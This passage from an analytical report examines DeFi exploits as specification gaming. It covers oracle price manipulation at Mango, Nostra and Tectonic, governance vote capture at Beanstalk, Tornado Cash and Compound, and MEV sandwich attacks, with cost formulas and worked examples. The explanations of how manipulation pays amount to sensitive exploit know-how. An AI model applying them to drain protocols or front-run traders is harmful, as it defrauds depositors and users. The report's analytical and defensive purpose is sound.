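C is the cost of moving the price, λ the lending limit, q the quantity of collateral and p′ the false price. B is the money the lender has available, and v is what the exploiter could have got by selling the collateral honestly. The minimum is there because no contract can lend more than it has. An exploiter who can push the price far enough takes all of B.

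C and B are largely independent. C depends on how much money other people have committed to trading the token, and B depends on how popular the lender is. A lender can therefore become unsafe without any change to its code or its feed, either because it attracts deposits or because traders lose interest in a token it accepted two years ago.

Adding more reporters does not necessarily raise C. Chainlink, the largest oracle network, has many independent computers collect prices and agree on a value before posting it, as Xiong and colleagues describe. This protects a lender from a reporter who lies or whose key is stolen. But if somebody has moved the market itself, honest reporters will agree on the manipulated price, however many of them there are.

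A false price also disables the lender's other safeguards, because they use the same price. While the price is high, the bad loan looks like one of the lender's safest. Liquidation can't begin until the price drops, and by then the collateral no longer covers the debt. Zbandut and Goldstein propose five measures of the risk that depositors face, but acknowledge that a single failure such as oracle manipulation can invalidate all five.

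### Mango Markets

Mango Markets, on the Solana blockchain, was a lender and an exchange for perpetuals, the bets with no closing date that Ostium also offered. Customers could borrow against the total value of their accounts, including paper profits on open bets. They could bet on the price of MNGO, Mango's own governance token. Mango got that price from an oracle that averaged quotes from three exchanges.

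The exploit took roughly thirty minutes on 11 October 2022, and its main facts were undisputed when US prosecutors later tried the exploiter, Avraham Eisenberg, in federal court for fraud and market manipulation. Eisenberg deposited about $5 million in each of two accounts and used them to take both sides of a large bet on MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges. The average price rose steeply, and the account that had bet on a rise showed an enormous profit. Mango's contracts counted that profit as collateral, so Eisenberg could withdraw over $100 million in other assets.

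Eisenberg did not use a flash loan, which could not have funded a plan that lasted half an hour. During that time, anyone who thought MNGO was overpriced could have sold it to him and made his plan more expensive. Before flash loans existed, designers had relied on this risk to deter manipulators. It didn't deter Eisenberg. His two deposits together came to about a tenth of what he took out, and even with the money he spent on MNGO, his total outlay was small compared with the withdrawal.

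Eisenberg stayed within Mango's borrowing limit because, at the oracle's price, his account was worth enough to cover the over $100 million he withdrew. The limit was meant to ensure that Mango's other customers could get their deposits back, but they could not, because the collateral behind the withdrawals was close to worthless. It consisted of a profit in one of his accounts that was owed by his other account, which had no means of paying it.

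This is specification gaming of class (a) under the test set out earlier. Eisenberg needed no stolen key or forged message, and the contracts ran as their designers had written them. The oracle was accurate in the sense that MNGO was trading at the reported prices on all three exchanges, mostly because Eisenberg was buying it. The designers presumably chose three exchanges so that no single market could set the price. A manipulator then had to pay to move the additional markets too, but this cost less because hardly anyone traded MNGO on any of them.

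The mistake at Mango was to treat any market price of MNGO, however accurately reported, as a guide to what $100 million worth of claims on MNGO would bring in. A faster or more accurate feed would have reported the same rise, so it is slightly misleading to call the exploit an oracle failure, as many people do.

### Nostra

The exploit of Nostra, a lender on the Starknet network, was smaller, but the reported price was far more absurd. On 17 September 2026, one account borrowed roughly $3.5 million in six different assets against NSTR, Nostra's own token. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning, according to estimates cited in Rekt's *Nostra* (2026). A human lender would almost certainly have noticed that the loans came to more than six times that amount.

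Nostra got its prices from Pragma, an oracle provider. The security firm BlockSec reconstructed the failure from the blockchain. Someone had set up a new, almost empty NSTR trading pool, and a price-tracking website appears to have adopted it as a reference. A small purchase there raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99. That price seems to have reached Pragma's feed, which averaged it with a normal price from another source to get about $50. An independent researcher calculated that the price Nostra used was about 8,306 times the real one.

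The same researcher put the true value of the collateral at roughly $421. Multiplying $421 by 8,306 gives about $3.5 million, the size of the loan. That leaves no margin for a lending limit, so the exploiter probably deposited somewhat more than $421, though still a trivial sum. The exploiter again used no flash loan. Another security firm, GoPlus, traced the exploiter's purchases of NSTR back to March and August, long before the pool existed.

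Mango's exploiter had to outbid everyone on three exchanges where people traded the token. Nostra's exploiter left the real market for NSTR alone and created a tiny one beside it, so C in the condition above was close to zero. Here the feed itself failed, because it mixed a correct price with a false one. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier research that divides an oracle's work into five stages, from creating a data point to disposing of it. As with Nostra, most of the trouble in the seven real exploits examined in that research came at the "election" stage, where the oracle settles on the value to report.

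It also shows how little protection a second source gives. With three sources, an oracle can report the median, or middle value, and a single absurd quote has almost no effect. The median of two sources is just their average, so one absurd quote can distort it. An oracle can still detect that its two sources disagree by a factor of thousands, but it has to be programmed to withhold the price when they do.

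Pragma said afterwards that it had warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. In March 2025, Nostra had stopped lending against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value roughly threefold, and it admitted then that it had no backup price source. As Rekt notes, the mechanism was different, but the earlier incident had already shown that Nostra would lend on whatever price it received.

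Pragma has an obvious interest in saying that it gave a warning, and Nostra has given no account to check this against. Nostra announced the exploit the day it happened, with lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations already suspended, and promised a post-mortem. It had not published one by 23 September, and none seems to have appeared since. Without one, the exploit is harder to classify. It was specification gaming if Pragma's written design was to combine its sources whatever they reported, but a bug if the design called for rejecting wild quotes and the code failed to do so. Pragma's statement is slight evidence for specification gaming, because a company that warned about the feed probably knew how it would behave.

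### Why the same failure kept recurring

Nostra was the third lender in three weeks to lose money through a false collateral price. On 27 August 2026, an exploiter drained almost $9 million from Moonwell, a lender on the Base network, by manipulating the price of a token called MAMO. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) describes the exploiter as well-capitalised. Moonwell then cut its borrowing caps to the smallest unit the software can represent, which prevented new loans.

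Three days later, an exploiter drove up the price of Tectonic's governance token, TONIC, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes and borrowed against it. The Block's *Crypto.com-linked Cronos network halts after Tectonic exploit estimated at $75 million* (2026) compares the method with the Mango trade of four years earlier. The first estimate of $75 million was too low. The Cronos team's post-mortem put the amount borrowed at $120.4 million across nine markets, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Tectonic's holdings fell from about $121.7 million before the exploit to around $3 million a day later, according to CCN's *Cronos Halts Blockchain After $75M Tectonic Price Manipulation Attack* (2026).

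Most of the money never left Cronos, because the network's validators stopped the blockchain and then restored it to an earlier state. The rollback erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of history, including transactions unrelated to Tectonic, and $9.2 million was still not recovered. The Cronos team called it a hard decision, since users expect a confirmed transaction to be final. The validators had in effect applied judgement that was not built into the lending contract, but doing so weakened the finality that makes people trust a blockchain.

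Hall and Stieger found that flash-loan exploits have moved away from price feeds and towards faults in protocols' own logic. These losses seem to conflict with that finding, but the study covered flash loans up to July 2024, and a flash loan can't be used to hold up a price for 20 minutes, so that part of their count leaves out such attacks. Manipulators may have gone back to using their own money because lenders became better at ignoring prices that change within a single transaction. This is a guess, though it fits the cases from 2026.

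**Thinly traded tokens.** The security firm Halborn says the root cause of the Tectonic exploit was an illiquid governance token, TONIC. The token had about $1.34 million of liquidity and a daily trading volume of about $11,000. TRM Labs counted more trading, about $305,000 in the week before the exploit, but Tectonic still lent nearly 400 times that amount. C can also be roughly estimated. If all the liquidity had been in one constant-product pool, half of it in dollars, raising the price a hundredfold would have taken about $6 million, a twentieth of what Tectonic had to lend, and the buyer could hope to get part of it back.

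No careful lender would knowingly accept those odds, but in three of the four cases (Mango, Tectonic and Nostra) the token was the lender's own. A governance token is more attractive to hold if its owners can borrow against it, and those owners vote on what the protocol accepts as collateral. If the price turns out to be false, most of the loss falls on people who deposited dollars or ether. The token's owners also suffer when the lender collapses, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they benefit every day the token is accepted and lose only if something goes wrong.

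Competition probably pushes other minor tokens onto the list in the same way. Big lenders already serve the owners of ether and bitcoin, so a small lender on a small network can most easily grow by accepting tokens the big ones refuse. If it declines a token, a rival may take it and its deposits. This is an inference from the incentives, not something lenders have admitted. It would explain why general knowledge of the danger has had so little effect, because a lender that refuses these tokens loses business immediately, while one that accepts them may go for years without an exploit.

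The usual precautions also have drawbacks. Averaging prices over time and capping loans against each token make manipulation less profitable, but a cap means turning away some borrowers, and an average is slow to reflect a real crash. A lender needs fresh prices to liquidate loans before the collateral falls below the debt. Many feeds already allow some delay. Xiong and colleagues explain that networks like Chainlink post a new price only when it has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed.

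On 4 September 2026, thirteen days before the Nostra exploit, Pragma's feed briefly gave wrong prices to another Starknet lender, Vesu. Vesu's contracts liquidated 47 of its borrowers' positions that should have been safe, affecting about $3 million in collateral. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that Vesu blamed the feed and said its own contracts had worked as intended. After the Nostra exploit, Pragma blamed the lender. Either company could be right about its own case, but that would not help the savers and borrowers.

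Pragma offers several ways of combining quotes, including a median, a time-weighted average and a volume-weighted price, and lets each protocol choose, according to the security firm Asymmetric Research. Pragma can then say that the protocol chose the method, and the protocol can say that Pragma supplied the price. Bonzo Lend divided responsibility in a similar way when it excluded third-party contracts from its bug bounty.

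Whether a feed is safe depends on two figures, one that the oracle provider is best placed to estimate and one that only the lender controls. Pragma could see which markets its NSTR price came from and how little money it would take to move them, while Nostra decided how much to lend on that price. Neither figure looks alarming alone, because many harmless feeds track tokens that are easy to manipulate and many sound lenders have $3.5 million available. Somebody had to compare the two and keep comparing them as markets and deposits changed. If Pragma did warn Nostra, people at both companies had the information they needed, but the contract still read only the price.

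## How were voting rules used to seize treasuries?

Protocols issue governance tokens mainly so that holders can vote, though Mango, Tectonic and Nostra also lent against theirs. The holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A winning vote can often rewrite a protocol's code or send its treasury to any address, so someone with enough votes doesn't need a false price. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) covers 28 attacks and similar incidents. The most common method, used in 14 of them, relied on a large holding of tokens.

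### What a token vote measures

DAOs usually can't give each person one vote, because a blockchain doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person. If each account had one vote, someone could take control by opening thousands of accounts at almost no cost. DAOs count tokens instead, since someone who owns many tokens presumably wants the protocol to do well and has more to lose from a bad decision. Token voting is meant to let people with a lasting stake decide, and it uses the number of tokens they hold when the contract counts as a proxy for that stake.

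The contract can read a voter's token balance, but not how long the voter will keep the tokens or what else they have bet on. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, gives the example of a trader who bets on a fall in the token's price and then votes for something harmful. The study also cites research that found abnormal trading before votes, including trades large enough to swing the result.

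In a typical DAO, a holder with more than a set number of tokens can submit a proposal, which includes a description and the code to run if it passes. Voting usually lasts several days, and the proposal needs a majority and a quorum, or minimum number of votes. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) examined 48 large DAOs. In 24 of them, holders vote on the blockchain, and the contract almost always lets anyone carry out the result. In the other 24, holders vote on a website and usually rely on trusted keyholders to carry out the result, which the keyholders can refuse to do.

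Suppose someone buys n tokens at a price p, votes, and sells them afterwards at a lower price p′. With f for fees and T for what the proposal delivers to them, the plan pays when

n(p − p′) + f < T.

The full price of the tokens doesn't appear, because the buyer gets most of it back. The left side is small if the exploiter holds the tokens too briefly for the price to fall, if so few people vote that a small n is enough, or if other holders misunderstand the proposal and vote for it.

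DAOs have one natural protection because they tend to keep much of their treasury in their own token, which would lose value as news of a theft spread. When Feichtinger and colleagues measured the treasury of ENS, a naming service, it was worth about two and a half times the tokens registered to vote, but only about a tenth as much without its own tokens.

### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued Bean, a token meant to be worth a dollar, without holding collateral for it. People who deposited Beans and certain other assets received votes. The protocol had not worked as first designed, and voters had approved more than a dozen changes in about nine months after its launch.

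An ordinary proposal had to wait for its voting period to end. An emergency rule let anybody carry out a proposal after only 24 hours if it had two-thirds of all votes, presumably so that an urgent repair would not have to wait when nearly everyone agreed. The contract measured agreement by the deposits it held when someone invoked the rule, so, as Stephens points out in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, a deposit made seconds earlier counted as much as one made months before.

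On 16 April 2022, a stranger with about 212,000 Beans on deposit submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, one of which would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. At a town hall the next day, the founders said they had noticed both because nobody had ever submitted a proposal without the development team knowing about it. They thought it was odd but took the second proposal for a duplicate of the first. According to Stephens, the harmful proposal pointed to an address that did not yet contain any code, so voters could not have read what it would do.

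Once the 24 hours had passed, the exploiter took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, deposited it in exchange for 79% of the votes, carried out the harmful proposal and repaid the loan. This all happened in one transaction, so nobody had a chance to vote against the proposal. The attack worked partly because Beanstalk was doing well. The founders explained that over the previous week far more money had gone into the pools that traded Beans, making it possible to acquire two-thirds of the votes at once.

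Most accounts put Beanstalk's loss at $181 million or $182 million, but the exploiter gained only about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's statement, counts about $77 million in users' assets other than Beans. The founders said the larger figure also included the Beans, at their value before the exploit. Without the money in the pools, nobody could sell a Bean for close to a dollar, so no one gained from that part of the loss. Stephens attributes the difference to loan repayments, fees and trading losses. This seems less likely, because the exploiter could repay the loan with the borrowed money, and at Aave's 2020 rate the fee on $1 billion would have been about $900,000.

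Rekt's *Beanstalk* traced about 24,800 ether to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and $250,000 to a Ukrainian war fund. Beanstalk's founders contacted the FBI and used powers they had kept over the contract to pause it and remove the voting system. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the team offered the exploiter a bounty for returning 90% of the money. At a town hall, the founders advised planning as if the money was gone.

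This was specification gaming. The founders said the emergency rule had been in the code and white paper since launch, and the contract followed it. They proposed adding resistance to flash loans, which was a new requirement rather than a correction of something already written down. The two-thirds threshold was supposed to show that nearly everyone with a stake agreed, but the exploiter met it with a stake that lasted for a single transaction.

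### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, the service that received the Beanstalk money, lost control of its own governance thirteen months later, in May 2023. Holders of its TORN token lock their tokens in a governance contract to vote. Someone submitted a proposal that would ostensibly penalise cheating participants in the network. The proposer said it used the same logic as an earlier proposal that had passed, and the holders approved it.

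The proposal contained an additional function that let the exploiter delete the proposal's code after the vote and put different code at the same address. The new code gave the exploiter 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The governance contract was meant to do what the holders had agreed to, but it recorded only their approval of an address, so the approval remained valid after the code at that address changed.

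A researcher known as samczsun, at the investment firm Paradigm, publicised the takeover on 20 May, according to Unchained. By then the exploiter had a majority. They withdrew 483,000 of the locked TORN and exchanged most of it for 485 ether, worth $890,000, according to a Nansen analyst quoted in The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). Other estimates of the theft range from about $750,000 to $1.1 million, probably because they value the tokens at different times and some include unsold tokens. The exploiter laundered part of the proceeds through Tornado Cash itself.

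Then the exploiter proposed to give control back. The proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, but a community member quoted in Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* pointed out that the holders had no choice. OpenZeppelin (2023) suggests that the exploiter may have cared more about selling tokens than about holding the protocol hostage.

Pahari and colleagues attribute disguised proposals to voters' lack of due diligence rather than to a flaw in the voting rules. That seems a little harsh here. A careful reader could have found the function that deleted the code and asked why a penalty needed it, as OpenZeppelin recommends. But nobody could have read the code that eventually ran, because it wasn't there during the vote. A rule that tied approval to the code itself would have served the holders better than more careful reading.

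### Buying votes when few people take part

In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders used an average of only 5% of all tokens in recent votes. Reading proposals takes time, voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and a small holder rarely changes the result. In a DAO with 10 million tokens and 5% turnout, a newcomer with 500,001 tokens can outvote everyone who usually votes.

Token holders in Synthetify, a protocol on Solana, had stopped paying attention to its governance. In 2023 an exploiter bought some of the tokens and submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone would oppose them. Nobody else voted, so the exploiter then passed a proposal that took the DAO's funds.

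Indexed Finance, a portfolio manager that had lost most of its users, was luckier. In November 2023, someone bought tokens to take its treasury, but its remaining supporters narrowly outvoted them. Six days later, another exploiter bought more tokens than the supporters could match. The supporters already had a proposal under way to lock the treasury permanently, and it would take effect first. Neither side wanted that, so the exploiter withdrew in return for about $10,000.

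*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) notes that ten of the 28 incidents relied on buying tokens that gave immediate voting power. Pahari and colleagues count five of these ten as failures.

An attacker can also pay for votes without buying the tokens. Suppose a proposal would cost token holders $10 million in total, and one of them owns a ten-thousandth of the tokens. That holder would lose $1,000 if it passed. If their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, selling it costs them $10 on average, so an offer of $20 looks attractive. If everyone reasons this way, a buyer can collect a majority for far less than the harm the proposal does. Feichtinger and colleagues found bribery of some kind in four of the 28 incidents. They also studied Paladin Lending, a service that let holders rent out their votes, and concluded in 2024 that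 it had too few tokens for an attack using it alone.

Many DAOs let token holders assign their votes to a delegate. Bribing delegates could be even cheaper, because a delegate may control many votes while owning few tokens. But delegates are usually known, at least by a pseudonym, and have a reputation to lose.

Giving large holders less than proportional weight does not limit their power if they can split their tokens among many accounts. Under a square-root rule, for example, 10,000 tokens in one account carry 100 votes. Split evenly among 100 accounts, they carry 10 votes per account, or 1,000 votes. With one token per account, they carry 10,000 votes, the same as if each token counted as one vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes this effect. It depends on one person being able to hold many accounts, the same problem that led DAOs to count tokens in the first place.

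### The Compound vote

Compound is one of the largest lenders on Ethereum. In 2024, a proposal to Compound needed at least 400,000 votes in favour and more votes for than against to pass. In May, a pseudonymous investor called Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked for 92,000 COMP, Compound's governance token, from the treasury to place in goldCOMP, their own investment vehicle. Delegates objected that the Golden Boys would control the money.

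OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, also noticed that about 325,000 COMP had left the exchange Bybit for new accounts in a similar pattern, according to alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*. A second attempt on 15 July received 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against, as recorded in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The third, on 24 July, was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

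Pahari and colleagues later identified 29 accounts in the winning bloc, which had acquired about 564,000 COMP through four exchanges over the previous four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. The total almost exactly matches the votes in favour, so hardly anybody outside the bloc can have supported the proposal. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Opponents had estimated the bloc at half its real size and had no time to respond.

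Pahari and colleagues suggest that opponents had also become complacent, casting fewer votes against each attempt. But Tally's records show that votes against rose by about 55,000 between the last two attempts. The surprise seems to have mattered more than apathy among the regular voters, although most COMP holders took no part at any stage.

Compound waits two days before carrying out a successful proposal. Opponents used the time to submit their own proposals, but Inverse Finance's *Proposal to Unpause COMP Market on FiRM* notes that these could not have passed in time to stop the transfer. The two sides negotiated instead. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reports that the bloc's proposal was cancelled on 30 July and the $24 million stayed in the treasury. In return, Compound's growth team offered a product that would pay 30% of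 each year's new reserves to people who locked up their COMP. The product would still need a vote, and in May 2025 a development contract listed staked COMP among the work to be done.

### An attack or a majority?

Before the result, Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin said that the bloc's actions could count as a governance attack if it persisted against the clear will of all the other delegates. The bloc did persist, and it had spread its tokens over many accounts, voted at the last moment, and supplied nearly all the votes for a proposal that benefited itself. The proposal might also have made the bloc's control permanent. alextnetto.eth and colleagues calculated that the bloc's share would rise from 6% to 11% of all COMP, because the Golden Boys could direct the votes of the tokens they received.

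Humpy called the talk of stealing misleading and said that the arrangement did not let the Golden Boys divert the money. According to the proposal on Tally, they could invest or withdraw only with permission from Compound's voters, but the proposal itself granted the permission to invest in advance. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes in Compound, added that even after voters approved a withdrawal, only the Golden Boys could carry it out.

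The better defence of the bloc is that it followed a procedure everybody knew. It had published its plan and debated it for almost three months, and Compound's holders could have changed the voting rules after either failed attempt. Most of its votes came from tokens it had bought. Those tokens were worth about $27 million at the time of the vote, more than the bloc was requesting, and they lost about $2 million in value when COMP fell by nearly 7% afterwards. The bloc therefore had a real stake in Compound, unlike the Beanstalk exploiter in its target. The opponents held only about 6% of COMP, and they had no better evidence than the bloc that they spoke for the silent majority.

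alextnetto.eth and colleagues compare the episode to the takeover of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco in 1988. But the buyers there paid the other shareholders for their shares, while Compound's other holders would have received nothing for the loss of control. Company law also has rules for the two things that angered people most. In the United States, a buyer who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it, and many countries restrict votes by large shareholders on deals with themselves. Compound had no such rules, and it isn't obvious that a contract could enforce them against pseudonymous accounts.

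The test set out at the start of the report doesn't settle whether the bloc's vote was specification gaming. The bloc used nothing that other users lacked, and the code followed its written design, so the answer depends on whether the outcome was a disaster by the designers' own standards. For a lender, that depends on whether savers get their money back. But a DAO's founders let the token holders decide the protocol's goals by voting. If the vote count alone determines what the holders want, no result that follows the rules can defeat their purpose.

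Beanstalk and Tornado Cash can be judged without relying on the vote count, because the Beanstalk exploiter had no lasting stake and the Tornado Cash voters had approved a description that didn't match what happened. The evidence for Compound is weaker, such as the delegates' objections and the bloc's interest in the result. On balance, the Compound case looks like specification gaming, mainly because the proposal would have used one narrow win to give the winners many more votes. Someone who thinks that buying votes is simply how token voting works could reasonably disagree.

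Compound's holders later appointed a vetoer who can cancel a proposal that has passed. The absence of this safeguard until then suggests a gap in the rules, but the veto leaves a person to decide which majorities count. Pahari and colleagues recount that a vetoer at another DAO, Venus, cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though most of the votes cast had supported it.

In August 2024 Compound also began lending selected delegates a total of 300,000 COMP from its treasury to increase participation. One delegate called the loans a "bulwark against DAO capture", according to DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025). Humpy supported the proposal to recall the tokens, which was made on the grounds that votes should belong to people who have risked their own money, the original case for token voting. Almost 70% of the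 votes were against the recall, including some cast by delegates who had received the tokens.

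## When does reordering transactions defeat the purpose of the rules?

Whoever assembles a block chooses the order in which its transactions run. They may put the newest transaction first, leave one out or add some of their own. Token holders can vote on a protocol's code and treasury, but not on this order. Ethereum's rules reward a validator for proposing a valid block, and a block can be valid whether or not its order is fair.

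For simple payments this hardly matters, because two unrelated payments leave the same balances in either order. In a liquidity pool, each trade changes the price for the next one. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, gave the resulting profit a name, miner extractable value. Since 2021 the M has usually stood for "maximal", because miners are not the only people who can control the order, and MEV now means any profit from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. The survey *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026) gives the definition as

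MEV(s, A) = max profit(s, σ), over all orderings σ of subsets of A.

Here s is the state of the blockchain before the block, and A is the set of available transactions, including any that the assembler adds. The formula gives the most that anyone could make, but people usually make less because they compete, pay fees and miss opportunities.

Mancino and Sevim recount that a trader called pmcgoohan warned on Reddit in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, that miners could put their own trades before and after a customer's. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin acknowledged the concern in a reply.

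### Sandwiches, arbitrage and liquidation

In the earlier pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000, a user who spends $100 gets about 90.9 tokens, ignoring fees. If somebody else's $100 purchase comes first, the user gets about 75.8. In a sandwich, a trading bot detects the user's order waiting in the public queue, buys just before it and sells just after it.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | What the trader receives |
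|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Bot spends $100 | $1,100 | 909.1 | 90.9 tokens |
| User spends $100 | $1,200 | 833.3 | 75.8 tokens |
| Bot sells its 90.9 tokens | $1,082 | 924.2 | $118 |

The bot makes $18, and the user pays an average of $1.32 per token instead of $1.10. An honest buyer who happened to come first would have cost the user just as much, but the bot bought only because it could see the user's order.

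Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount to receive. If this user asks for at least 90 tokens, the exchange cancels the trade rather than deliver 75.8, so a sandwich can take at most about 0.9 of a token. But a strict minimum also cancels trades when the price moves without any attack, and the user still pays the network fee. Some people set the minimum far too low or not at all. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) describes a trader who tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for another dollar token in March 2025 and received about 5,000. A minimum anywhere near 220,000 would have stopped the trade.

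*Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* (2024) lists arbitrage, liquidations and sandwich attacks as the kinds of MEV that researchers measure most often. Many people consider the first two useful, because arbitrage evens out prices and liquidation protects lenders. A bot that hurries to collect the liquidation discount is doing what the designers wanted.

Even so, competition for useful MEV can be wasteful. Daian and colleagues watched two bots compete for an arbitrage worth some $267 by sending 85 bids in about 14 seconds, each offering a higher fee to run first. The losing transaction also ended up in the block, where it took up space and achieved nothing. The opportunity probably came from a typing error in which someone offered to buy tokens at ten times the market rate. On a public comment page, people begged the owner of one successful bot to return money they said they had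 lost through such mistakes, although nobody can verify their stories.

Whether a sandwich is specification gaming depends on which rule is meant. The pool's pricing formula works as intended. The weak point is the usual practice of ordering transactions by fee, which treats the fee as a proxy for how much someone needs to go early. A liquidator's high fee fits that purpose reasonably well, but a sandwich bot's fee reflects only how much it can take from the trader it jumps ahead of. Sandwiches therefore seem to belong in class (a), though they differ from the earlier cases because the designers had been warned and launched anyway. The designers needed some ordering rule, and using one they knew could be abused doesn't mean they approved of the abuse.

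### How much MEV people have measured

Daian and colleagues counted only trades that ran inside a single transaction and left the bot with more of every asset it traded. Such trades are a small part of MEV, and they presented their total of over $6 million as a lower bound. Qin, Zhou and Gervais (2021), in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, searched 32 months of Ethereum's history for sandwiches, arbitrage and liquidations. They counted a sandwich when a purchase, somebody else's purchase and a matching sale appeared in that order in one block, with the amount sold within 10% of the amount bought. They found 750,529 sandwiches, which earned $174.34 million. The rest of the $540.54 million total came from arbitrage and liquidations.

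In the newest measurement, *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched six blockchains up to June 2026 for sandwiches on trades that were supposed to be safe from them, for instance because the user had avoided the public queue. They included cases where the bot's two trades fell in different blocks. To exclude ordinary traders who buy and sell a lot, they kept only bots with at least 100 apparent sandwiches, whose sandwiches were mostly profitable and made up at least a quarter of their trading.

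| Source | Period | What it counts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daian and colleagues | To early 2019 | Arbitrage within one Ethereum transaction | Over $6 million |
| Qin and colleagues | December 2018 to August 2021 | Sandwiches, arbitrage and liquidations on Ethereum | $540.54 million |
| Chi and colleagues, in Mancino and Sevim | Before September 2022 | Sandwiches and arbitrage on Ethereum | About $675 million |
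| Wu and colleagues, in Mancino and Sevim | August 2023 to March 2025 | Arbitrage between DeFi and company-run exchanges, by 19 traders | $233.8 million |
| Heimbach and colleagues | July 2023 to June 2026 | Sandwiches on protected trades, six blockchains | Over $346 million after fees |

These figures cover overlapping periods and come from different methods, so adding them together or reading a trend into them would be misleading. They also measure what bots earned rather than what users lost. On Ethereum, fees consumed 59% of the gross profit from sandwiching private trades, so users lost considerably more than the bots kept.

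More than 99% of the $346 million came from Solana, where Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches. They also counted almost 1.8 million in Ethereum's public queue, with a median profit of around $10. A sandwich usually costs one person a small amount, which may be why it gets less attention than the sudden collapse of a lender.

### Selling the right to choose the order

In 2021, Flashbots, a research and development organisation, responded to the bidding wars by moving them out of the public queue. Traders who search for MEV, called searchers, could privately send miners a bundle of transactions in a fixed order, along with a payment. Mancino and Sevim report that within five months, mining pools with over 97% of Ethereum's computing power had adopted Flashbots' software.

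Sandwich attacks moved into the new channel, Flashbots, which carried 48% of them between May 2020 and March 2022, according to a study by Weintraub and colleagues that Mancino and Sevim summarise. Miners earned more, searchers earned less because they now had to outbid one another for a place, and users were no better off. Qin and colleagues also disputed the claim that private auctions relieved the network. They found that traffic from competing bids had not fallen substantially.

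In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, and Flashbots introduced MEV-Boost, which divides the work of making a block:

1. Searchers send bundles to builders, specialists who assemble whole blocks.
2. Each builder offers a block to a relay, together with a payment for the validator.
3. The relay shows the validator the payment and a short summary of the block, called a header, but not the transactions.
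4. The validator signs the header of the best offer, which commits it to that block.
5. The relay releases the contents, and the network receives the block.

The validator must commit before seeing the contents because it could otherwise copy the searchers' trades and keep the profit. Flashbots argues that this arrangement gives every validator the same access to MEV, whatever its size. Without it, large validators could hire the best traders, earn more than small ones and gradually take over the network.

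Within two months, over 85% of blocks came through this system, and validators kept about 90% of the profits while builders kept the rest. But very few firms came to build most of the blocks. Mancino and Sevim cite one study in which two builders produced over 85% of blocks, and another in which three produced about 80% between October 2023 and March 2024. The problem seems to have persisted into spring 2026, when The MEV Letter, a weekly research digest, listed a podcast called "Why Only 3 Builders Control All of Ethereum".

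Stake became somewhat less concentrated among validators, but the power to order transactions did not spread out with it. DSHR's Blog, which is critical of cryptocurrency, noted in May 2024 that the five largest validator pools held 44.7% of the stake, down from 58.4% a year earlier, while a single block producer claimed 57.9% of the rewards. MEV-Boost may have protected small validators as Flashbots intended, although these figures can't show that it caused the drop in the pools' share.

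### The relay failure of April 2023

MEV-Boost depends on the relay keeping a block's contents secret until the validator has made a binding commitment. On 3 April 2023 one relay released a block's contents without such a commitment. According to Flashbots, quoted on DSHR's Blog, the relay checked that the validator had correctly signed a header but not that the header itself was valid, so it accepted a commitment that the network would reject.

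The validator's operator put the released transactions in a different block, in an order that broke up the sandwich trades. Trading bots that had bought tokens expecting to sell them moments later lost about $25 million. US prosecutors later charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with fraud over the incident.

The relay was supposed to release a block's contents only against a real commitment to publish the block. It used a signature as a proxy for that commitment, and somebody found a way to supply the signature without the commitment. This was a bug, class (b), though it resembles specification gaming. Flashbots fixed it by making the relay publish the block successfully before sharing the contents, which restores the documented behaviour. The oracle check that accepted an invalid signature at Bonzo Lend was a similar bug.

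Most of the losses fell on bots that were taking money from ordinary traders, so the victims got little sympathy. The financial columnist Matt Levine wrote that the brothers had allegedly front-run the front-runners. DSHR's Blog objected that sandwich bots act on orders anybody can see, while the contents of this block were private. Levine soon made a similar distinction and said the conduct was closer to hacking. The blog also complained more generally that MEV-Boost removed the need to trust validators only by adding a relay that everyone has to trust. The incident supports that complaint, since one missing check in a relay exposed every trader whose bundle was in the block.

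### Hiding trades from the bots

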